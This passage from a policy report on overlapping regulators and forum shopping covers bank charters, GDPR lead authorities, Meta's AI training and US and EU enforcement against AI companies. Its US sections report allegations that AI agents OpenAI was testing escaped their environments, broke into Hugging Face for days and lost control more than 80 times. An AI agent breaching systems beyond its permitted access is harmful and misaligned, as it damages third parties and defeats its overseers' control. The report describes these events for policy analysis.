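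Rezende also found that banks that had switched in the previous four years were more likely to fail than other banks with the same ratings. Their yearly risk was 0.74%, compared with 0.27%. Switching did not necessarily cause these failures, but the ratings seem to have made the switchers look safer than they were.

Two banks that failed in 2009 illustrate how this can happen. Colonial Bank left the OCC in 2008, when the agency was preparing to downgrade it. Silverton Bank joined the OCC in 2007 and kept its good rating of 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses before it joined. At its first full examination of Silverton, in June 2008, the OCC cut the rating to 5, the worst possible.

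Rezende's results are more worrying than Rosen's, partly because they cover the 2008 crisis. Rezende also notes that, even in Rosen's data, banks that switched after 1991 failed more often. But neither study can fully measure how regulators treat banks that might leave. When JPMorgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. If fear of such losses makes regulators lenient towards every bank, comparing switchers with other banks will miss part of the harm.

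The University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* (2019) describes research finding that many new banks choose the most stringent federal regulator to improve their reputation. But Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions about which states to enter were related to how lenient the state examiners were.

Congress abolished the thrift office after the crisis and made it harder for banks facing serious enforcement orders to switch charters. Banks still change charters often enough to matter. In *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026), a banking lawyer reports that more banks are considering a change and attributes this mainly to their plans for growth.

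### Choosing a lead authority in Europe

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says companies may not use the GDPR's main-establishment rule for forum shopping, and in February 2024 it issued a stricter test. According to McDonagh's *European Data Protection Board Clarifies the One Stop Shop Test*, a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to have those decisions carried out.

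Suppose Larkspur, the chatbot company from the earlier example, has its European headquarters in Dublin and another office in Paris:

| Where Larkspur decides how to use Europeans' data | Lead authority under the EDPB's test |
|---|---|
| Dublin | Ireland's |
| Paris, if that office can make the others comply | France's |
| California | None, so each national authority can act |

McDonagh disputes the last row, reading the GDPR much as Lokke Moerel did in criticising the CNIL's fine against Google. On that reading, Larkspur would still have an Irish lead authority even if every decision were made in California. McDonagh also cites the French court that upheld the fine, which held that a company has no lead authority if it has neither a central administration nor a decision-making office in the EU. Larkspur has a central administration in Dublin, so this rule would not apply to it.

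The EDPB's test makes forum shopping harder, because a company has to move its decision-making as well as its postal address. The company must prove where it makes decisions, and other authorities can challenge its claim. But its evidence may include records and privacy policies that it wrote itself. A company that prefers the Irish regulator can also still move its decision-makers to Dublin.

Concurrent jurisdiction did not end forum shopping by companies either. Gentile and Lynskey point out in *Deficient by Design?* (2022) that before the GDPR, several national authorities could claim the same case. Each applied its own standards, which gave companies a reason to look for the most favourable country.

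### Complainants and enforcers shop too

In June 2024 the campaign group noyb asked authorities in 11 countries to stop Meta from using people's posts to train AI. It needed only one of them to act. The GDPR also lets people sue where they live, so a court in Cologne could hear a case about Meta's AI training even though Meta's lead regulator is Irish (OLG Köln, 2025, headnote). A month after that court refused to stop the training, a Dutch foundation asked another German court to stop it and also failed.

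Repeated cases against a company can correct a mistake, but they also increase the risk of a false alarm, just as adding a second regulator does, because the company's opponents need to win only one of them.

Enforcers sometimes choose a court for speed. Texas and other states sued Google in Texas in December 2020 over its advertising technology, but a panel of judges moved the case to New York to join related private suits. In January 2023 the Justice Department sued over much of the same conduct in Virginia, in a federal court known for fast trials. The judge refused Google's request to move that case to New York too, and the department won most of it in April 2025. By then the states' case had returned to Texas, after Congress gave states more control over where their antitrust cases are heard, but it had not reached trial.

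An enforcer may also prefer a court where it is more likely to win. For years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could bring many fraud cases before its own administrative judges. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that the agency had won against 90% of defendants in contested cases there, compared with 69% in federal court. The agency may have sent its stronger cases to its own judges, so the gap doesn't prove bias. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties.

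Choosing a court for speed is easier to defend than choosing one for its likely verdict. A fast court can still rule against the government, and delay usually benefits a company that is breaking the law.

### Three kinds of conflict

Authorities that act separately may impose different penalties for the same breach. The Dutch fine against Clearview AI, for example, was about 50% larger than the Italian one. Such differences can be unfair, but they don't stop a company from obeying the law.

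Authorities may also read the same rule differently. Norway's urgent ban on Meta's advertising in 2023, for example, went further than anything Ireland had yet ordered. A company can normally comply with both by following the stricter one, although it may have to give up something the law allows.

The most serious conflict occurs when a company cannot obey one authority's order without breaking another's. For example, one authority might order Larkspur to delete its chat records while another orders it to keep them.

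### Meta's AI training

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its AI models on Europeans' public posts, which dated back years. It paused the plan that June at the DPC's request, then announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. Meta relied on its legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, and users who wanted to object had to fill in a form.

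Within a week in May, two regulators and a court took positions:

| Date (2025) | Authority | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Ireland's DPC | Meta has made improvements and may proceed under supervision |
| 22 May | Hamburg's data protection authority | Takes the first step towards an urgent ban in Germany |
| 23 May | Higher Regional Court of Cologne | Refuses to stop the training, after a summary examination |
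| 27 May | Hamburg's data protection authority | Drops its plan for a ban |

*DPC statement on Meta AI* (Data Protection Commission, 2025) described improvements that companies made after talks with the regulator. Meta also had to report back in October, according to *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog* (Kroet, 2025).

heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, accepted AI training on posts published after mid-2024, when Meta had announced its plans. He objected to the use of older posts, whose authors could not have expected it. *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter, 2025) explains that an urgent order could have stopped Meta from training on the older posts in Germany for up to three months.

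Such an order would have meant that the two regulators read the GDPR differently, but Meta could have complied with both by leaving out older German posts. The DPC had allowed Meta to use the posts but had not required it to.

Hamburg gave up its plan after the Cologne ruling, in agreement with the other German authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order* records that the Hamburg authority wanted a consistent European approach. But Fuchs had not changed his mind, and Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court* quotes him as expecting the EU's Court of Justice to decide the question eventually.

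The Cologne court may also have deferred to Ireland. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critical account, reports that the judges said at the hearing they would probably have to agree with the DPC's assessment. The DPC's statement, published the night before, was one page long and cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch relies on two attendees, one of them involved on the plaintiff's side. Their accounts were consistent, but the official minutes record almost nothing of the discussion.

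If this is right, the three authorities provided less independent scrutiny than one would expect from three. They avoided a conflict because one court gave a lot of weight to the lead authority's view, and another regulator then deferred to the court. That may have been reasonable on a difficult legal question, but it increased the chance that a mistake by the DPC would go uncorrected.

Waiting for a final ruling also risks harm here that is hard to reverse. Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training incorporates data into a model irrevocably, and that current technology cannot remove its influence. An objection works only for future training. If the Court of Justice eventually agrees with Fuchs, it can order Meta to pay damages or stop using a model, but it can't easily restore users to their position in May 2025.

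The Cologne case also raised the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The plaintiff, a consumer organisation, argued that Meta would do this by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, but the court disagreed. National courts must not contradict the European Commission's decisions under this law, a duty that is hard to follow when a decision is unpublished. The Commission had not yet published its April 2025 decision about Meta's advertising, and Wojtas and Mecklenburg note in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA* that the court ruled without it and without referring the question to the Court of Justice.

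### "Pay or consent"

The Commission's decision concerned an offer Meta introduced in November 2023. Europeans could pay a monthly fee to use Facebook and Instagram without advertising, or use them for free and agree to tracking. Meta needed users' consent because it had already lost its arguments that contract or legitimate interest justified behavioural advertising.

Two laws apply to this offer. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. The Digital Markets Act uses the GDPR's definition of consent, but it also requires platforms to provide a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse consent.

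The EDPB said in April 2024 that large platforms could not, in most cases, obtain valid consent by offering users only a choice between paying and being tracked. It suggested that they consider a free version without behavioural advertising. A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act because Meta had offered users that choice from March to November 2024 without an equivalent, less personalised alternative.

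The two bodies reached similar conclusions, and Meta could have satisfied both with one change to its product, but complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements in November 2024 and promised the Commission further changes from January 2026. Those advertisements still use some data, so a data protection authority could still object to a version that the Commission accepts. In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, which would have been more useful before Meta designed its offer.

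### How often orders are impossible to obey together

None of the enforcement disputes described so far ended with a company bound by two orders it could not obey at once. This doesn't prove that such conflicts are rare everywhere, because nobody seems to have counted them systematically. But critics of overlapping enforcement often warn about these conflicts and can rarely name one.

In the classic example of conflicting rulings, an American court found that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, had illegally divided markets with the American company DuPont. In 1952 it ordered ICI to transfer some British nylon patents back to DuPont. ICI had already promised a licence under those patents to another British company, British Nylon Spinners, which persuaded the English courts to stop the transfer. The American order had allowed for this by not requiring ICI to do anything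 that would break another country's law.

A more recent near-example is a private lawsuit in which a court order conflicted with a general legal duty rather than with a regulator's order. In May 2025 an American judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output that privacy laws might require it to delete. The court-ordered duty ended that September.

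Direct conflicts are probably rare because most enforcement orders forbid something, and a company can obey two prohibitions at once, even if one is much broader. Conflicts are more likely when authorities require a company to do something specific, such as keep evidence, release technical information or redesign a product.

### Double punishment in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. This principle, known as *ne bis in idem*, also covers administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal punishment. The Court of Justice explained how it applies to overlapping regulators in two judgments of 22 March 2022, *bpost* and *Nordzucker*.

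Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 because its discounts discriminated against some customers. The following year, the competition authority fined it €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts. A court later annulled the first fine because the discounts were not discriminatory, and bpost argued that it could not be punished for them again.

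The court held that two proceedings concern the same offence if the facts are identical, even if the laws are different. A final acquittal also counts. But a second punishment can still be lawful if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and several conditions are met:

- Clear rules let the company foresee that both laws might apply.
- The authorities coordinate their work and act close together in time.
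- The penalties together are no heavier than the offences deserve.

Both fines in the *bpost* case could in principle be justified, because one law opened the postal market to competition and the other prevented abuses in markets generally.

*Nordzucker* concerned two authorities enforcing the same competition rule. Germany had punished a cartel of sugar producers in 2014, in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria then wanted to act against two of the producers, partly because of that call. The court held that Austria could proceed if the German decision covered only Germany, but could not punish the companies again if Germany had already punished the cartel's effects or aims in Austria.

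These rules often allow a second enforcer to act. By analogy with *Nordzucker*, several data protection authorities can probably fine Clearview for violating the rights of people in their own countries, but they shouldn't each fine it for violations across Europe. A GDPR fine for Meta's original "pay or consent" offer would be closer to *bpost*, because the Commission acted under a different law. The data protection authority would have to coordinate with the Commission and take its €200 million fine into account. A long delay would make the authority's fine easier to challenge.

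A later penalty can bar an earlier one if it becomes final first. Italy fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its rigged diesel emissions tests, and Volkswagen appealed. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018, and it accepted that fine. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the German decision could bar the Italian fine because the German decision became final first. The German fine was much larger, so losing the Italian one would do little to weaken deterrence. But a company facing two authorities could try to quickly accept a small fine from one to block a larger one from the other. The test in *Nordzucker* limits this tactic, because a small fine for conduct in one country does not protect the company elsewhere.

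### "Piling on" in the United States

American constitutional law gives companies less protection against double punishment. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 that a state and the federal government may both prosecute the same act, because each is a separate sovereign. The ban on double jeopardy does not cover most civil penalties.

The main restraint at the federal level is a Justice Department policy, announced in May 2018, against what it calls "piling on". Prosecutors must coordinate within the department when several of its offices pursue the same company. They should also try to coordinate with other federal, state and foreign enforcers, and consider what the company is already paying them. Full additional penalties can still be appropriate if the misconduct was especially bad, a statute requires them, or the company was slow to disclose and cooperate.

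That September, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras agreed to an $853 million penalty over bribery. The Justice Department let 80% of the money go to Brazil and split the rest equally with the SEC. All the authorities could still establish what Petrobras had done, but the company did not have to pay each of them the full sum.

The policy binds only the Justice Department, so a state attorney general can ignore it, and a company cannot enforce it in court. A federal settlement normally does not stop states that have not signed it from suing, which is why 33 states could continue their case against Live Nation.

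One enforcer's settlement sometimes blocks a penalty from another. Harmon Industries discovered in 1987 that workers at its Missouri factory had been dumping solvents behind the building. It reported this to the state, which supervised a clean-up and settled in 1993 without a fine. The Environmental Protection Agency still wanted a penalty, and one of its administrative judges set it at $586,716. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the state's settlement prevented the agency from imposing it. Another appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2002, in a case from Colorado, so whether a state settlement blocks a federal penalty may depend on where the factory is.

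The Harmon decision was fair to a company that had reported its own violation and paid for the clean-up. But as a general rule, it would let a lenient state protect polluters from the federal agency that is supposed to back up the state. A better rule would give credit for the clean-up and the self-report without ending the second agency's case.

### What each remedy costs

Each of the usual remedies for conflict takes away some of the independence that makes a second authority useful:

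| Remedy | Problem it addresses best | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting earlier fines | Excessive total penalties | Low: each authority can still investigate and find a violation |
| Duty to consult | Accidental contradictions | Low in law, but high if authorities routinely defer |
| Binding dispute resolution | Different readings of one rule | Moderate: the losing authority must accept the result |
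| Case allocation | Duplicate work and conflicting orders | High: usually only one authority investigates |

Crediting earlier fines against later ones should usually be the first remedy, because it limits the punishment without limiting the investigation. However, it can't resolve conflicting rulings on what the law means, and it reduces the later authority's reward for bringing a case, which matters if the authority keeps the money it collects or wants a large fine for publicity.

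Consultation can give an authority facts it lacks. But the Meta case shows that a short statement from the lead authority can easily replace an independent judgment. The authority giving its opinion should therefore explain its legal reasoning and identify the evidence it has checked. The other authority can then disagree on a specific point, or accept the opinion on its merits rather than just for consistency.

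Binding dispute resolution is more intrusive, but it can strengthen a weak decision, as the EDPB's votes did in several Irish cases. It works best when the authorities have investigated enough to disagree about something concrete, and it needs an urgent procedure for conduct that is hard to reverse.

Case allocation prevents the most conflict, but it also removes the most backup if a regulator fails. It makes sense for routine cases, where a second investigation would mostly repeat the first. Using it everywhere to avoid impossible orders would do more harm than good, because those orders seem to be rare and missed violations are a more frequent problem. A narrower solution is to let both authorities investigate, but require them to agree before either one orders a company to keep, delete or change something the other has an interest in. If they can't agree, a court can rule on just that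 order. A clause like the one in the ICI case, which excuses a company whenever another authority objects, is riskier, because a company could escape a strict order by finding a friendly regulator to contradict it.

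## Who enforces against AI companies in the United States

No federal agency is responsible for licensing or inspecting AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general can sue them under general consumer law. Three states have also passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI. None of the suits had reached a verdict, so their claims about the company were still allegations.

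### Consumer law has many enforcers

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a broadly similar law. Jurisdiction is concurrent, so if Larkspur advertises its chatbot as safe while hiding the broken filter, the FTC and every state where it has customers can each sue without the others' permission. AI developers have no equivalent of the national charter that shielded banks from some state laws after 2004.

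States often have stronger remedies than the FTC, which generally cannot obtain a penalty for a first violation of the FTC Act's general ban. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money in court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation of state law and alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one million of those users as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A judge would probably award far less, but a penalty of that size is still a serious threat to the company.

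Consumer law mainly covers what a company sells and says, so it is poorly suited to cases where a company harms outsiders while testing an unreleased model. An enforcer can argue that the company lied about its safety practices, or it can use public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. Courts disagree about how broadly that law applies. California's courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker.

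### Frontier laws with a single enforcer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Jurisdiction is exclusive because a case to recover the penalty can be "brought only by the Attorney General".

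California's separate law on identifying AI-generated content lets the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel sue (*Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*). More officials can therefore sue over missing labels on AI images than over a developer's failure to follow its own plan for preventing catastrophe.

A California State Assembly analysis records several late changes that weakened SB 53. The changes barred local governments from regulating frontier models, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Florida complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, over 850,000 times the new maximum penalty.

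The bill text published by the California Legislature also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that hackers could use. But secrecy makes it less likely that another enforcer will step in when a regulator fails, as the Los Angeles city attorney did after learning about Wells Fargo's fake accounts from a newspaper.

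SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Late changes to the bill had limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

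More enforcers would not have helped, because the reporting rule did not cover the incident. SB 53's exclusive enforcement has therefore not yet been tested by a clear violation that the attorney general ignored.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) resembles SB 53 but is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments cut one maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the other from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

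| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| "Large" developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

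A clear advantage of New York's design is that a new office in the financial services department will write detailed rules. PYMNTS expects document-heavy reviews because the department has a record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations. The attorney general can also ask a court to order changes. But the department decides whether to pass incident reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the department misjudges a report, the attorney general, the official who can sue, may never see it.

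Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company that operates in California, New York and Illinois will have three possible enforcers, each with its own statute. This provides some backup even if each state has only one enforcer. However, New York copied some of California's key definitions. This makes compliance cheaper, but an incident too minor for one state's law may also be too minor for the other's.

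### From the first state suit to California's

In July 2023, years before any state sued OpenAI, the FTC began investigating the company, partly over the same leak of conversation titles that led Italy to ban ChatGPT. It is not known to have brought a case as a result. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. But that December it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, citing the president's AI policy.

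The main public steps against OpenAI in 2026 were:

| Date (2026) | Authority | Action | Had another authority acted? | New or copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Sues over ChatGPT's safety | The FTC had asked questions, but no state had sued | New |
| August | 15 states, led by Iowa | Investigate the Hugging Face break-in | Florida had sued, but over ChatGPT | New subject |
| Mid-October | FTC | Confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, the 15 states | Overlaps, but adds Anthropic |
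| 14 October | Eight states | Sue separately over ChatGPT's safety | Yes, Florida | Largely shared, with some new claims |
| 16 November | California | Sues over testing and safety claims | Yes, Iowa and Arizona | Similar theory, new facts |

Florida's attorney general sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in state circuit court. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four under the state's consumer law, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraud and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for families while the chatbot encouraged suicide and gave advice on murder. Reuters reported that Florida asked the court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models.

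Florida also accuses OpenAI of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy, but it sued under Florida law, treating the alleged breach as an unfair practice and disclaiming every federal claim. A state that sues under the federal law must notify the FTC, which can join the case. The state also can't start such a case while the FTC is suing the same company under the same rule. By relying on its own law, Florida kept control of its case and made it harder for OpenAI to move it to federal court.

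Several states also jointly subpoenaed OpenAI in June, so Florida was not the only state looking into the company before the break-in.

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an Axios report cited in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is the only one of these authorities known to have demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, which matters because a similar failure could occur at any frontier developer. However, a subpoena is an early step, and the agency had not accused either company of breaking the law.

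Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI on the same day. They used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The main accusation, that OpenAI called a harmful product safe, is close to Florida's. It also follows the approach states used against Meta over teenagers and social media, which ended in a large settlement that August.

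Some claims are new. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Arizona alleges that the company hid hacking by agents that had escaped its test environments. Montana and Arkansas bring claims under their own privacy laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

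OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, that many competitors lack. In a statement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The state's case concerns how OpenAI tests models, whereas the earlier suits were mostly about how people use ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had promised close monitoring, but by its own account it learned it had lost control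 only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attorney general, who has sole power to seek SB 53's penalties, thus turned to older laws that other enforcers can also use. (District attorneys and some city attorneys can bring unfair competition cases too.)

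OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company pointed to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards. These measures might persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier safety promises were misleading.

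### How independent are these enforcers?

No regulator discovered the break-in. Hugging Face told OpenAI about it, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. The break-in was already public when the states and the FTC investigated it, as was the conduct in the Capital One case when New York took over from the federal government. Concurrent enforcement works well once a violation is public, but the 2026 cases provide no evidence that it would uncover a hidden one.

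The October suits also draw on much of the same evidence, which Zweifel-Keegan describes as a limited set that includes chat logs and whistleblower accounts. If a whistleblower was mistaken, eight complaints could repeat the mistake. The eight suits are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the law than eight suits based on separate evidence would be.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office, which was investigating the company, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A second enforcer with subpoena powers can therefore learn things that public reports leave out, even about an incident that others are already investigating. But California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says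 it has engaged constructively. If the allegations are right, the state still doesn't know what most of the failures were.

The suits have separate judges and, where a jury decides, separate juries. This makes it more likely that at least one court will recognise a real violation, but also that at least one will find a violation where there was none. If OpenAI had done nothing unlawful and each of the nine courts hearing the ChatGPT cases independently had a 5% chance of wrongly ruling against it, there would be a 37% chance of at least one wrong ruling. The true figure would be lower, because the courts will see similar evidence and appeals could correct some errors.

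The harm from a wrong ruling depends on the remedy. If an Idaho court wrongly fines OpenAI for deceiving people in Idaho, the company loses money, but if the court wrongly stops OpenAI from training a model, it delays the model for everyone, including people in the other 49 states, whose courts might have refused to order that.

### Attempts to stop the states

A federal law could remove much of this overlap by preempting state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

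Supporters tried again that autumn by proposing to add preemption to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final bill did not include preemption.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Mondaq, it directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, and no federal statute sets a national standard that would override these laws, so the order relies on indirect pressure. The Justice Department must create a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department must list objectionable laws, and states could lose some broadband funding. The order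 also calls for draft legislation that would not preempt state laws protecting children.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In April it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Such lawsuits are harder to win because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about California's pork rules, that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects in other states. Developers could still argue that a law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to publish statements against their will.

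The order may have had more effect on bills that were not yet law. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah that it opposed a Republican's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died. New York still finished its law the following month. Federal pressure on state bills also predates the order. Pho recounts that eight members of Congress from California intervened in 2024 against SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

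### One standard or many

The best argument for a national standard is that developers train a model once and sell it everywhere. A state that restricts training imposes its choice on people in other states who had no vote, and the strictest state may set the rule for the whole country. The executive order warns of "50 discordant" state standards. Different definitions, audits and deadlines could be especially hard on small companies, which have fewer lawyers. Federal agencies also have classified information and technical experts that most states lack, which matters if a model could help someone build a weapon. Supporters add that differing state laws could slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up.

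The states reply that Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. If it preempted state laws without replacing them, no rule would cover some dangerous conduct, however many enforcers there were. The 36 attorneys general argued that AI poses significant risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones.

States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's law can produce evidence for federal policy, and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. State attorneys general also don't answer to the president, so a company that won over the White House would still have to deal with officials from both parties. Most of the attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, but those of Arizona and California are Democrats.

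The patchwork argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small start-ups are exempt from them. A company can meet both states' deadlines for reporting an ordinary incident, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, by reporting within 72 hours. The argument is much stronger against the court orders that Florida and some of the eight states want, because a company can't train a model in one state while obeying a ban on training it in another.

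A good argument for uniform rules does not justify having only one enforcer. The federal law on children's online privacy overrides inconsistent state rules, but both the FTC and the states can enforce it. Congress could do the same for frontier AI. It could set one standard for training and testing, let states sue when the federal agency does not, and send any request to halt training to a federal court. The main bills before Congress in late 2026, however, would leave stronger state laws in place.

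## Who enforces against AI companies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in all member countries, and only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. EU countries cannot bring their own cases against these developers under the Act, whereas American states can sue OpenAI themselves. But privacy, platform, consumer and criminal laws also apply to AI companies, and these were the only laws regulators could use in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs.

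### Models and products

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from an AI system, which is a product that uses a model. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of model developers and requires it to assign the work to its AI Office. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, such as large cyberattacks. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are legal, supervise most AI systems.

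In July 2026 the EU moved supervision of some of those systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The Act already let the Office supervise a system if one company had made both the system and its model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) made that power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the Office exclusive power over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

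National authorities remain responsible for some AI systems even when the same company made both the system and the underlying model, including systems used in medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise businesses that use another company's AI.

If Larkspur trained its own model, the AI Office would therefore be the only AI Act enforcer for both the model and the chatbot. If it built the chatbot on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the chatbot and the Office would supervise the model's developer.

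The amendments say that enforcement should not create "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". They treat overlap as a cost and say little about its value as a backup. They also acknowledge that countries were late in setting up their arrangements to enforce the Act, and this delay is a good reason not to rely on national authorities alone.

### Asking the Office to act

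A national authority that has good reason to suspect a violation in an AI system the Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will act and, if not, why. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models, but Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply.

The other route is a panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers, so it has no duty to do so.

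If the Office declines, no other authority can bring the AI Act case. A member country could sue the Commission for failing to act, but the suit would be hard to win where the law leaves the decision to the Commission. The American deposit insurer has a much stronger backup power, because it can take over a case that a bank's main regulator neglects.

National authorities may also lack the facts they need to make a request. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 at the earliest, companies under the Office's supervision will report serious incidents to the Office, which must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. For many technology companies that country will be Ireland, so a company's choice of country will still affect which national regulator hears about a problem first.

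### What the Office can do, and has done

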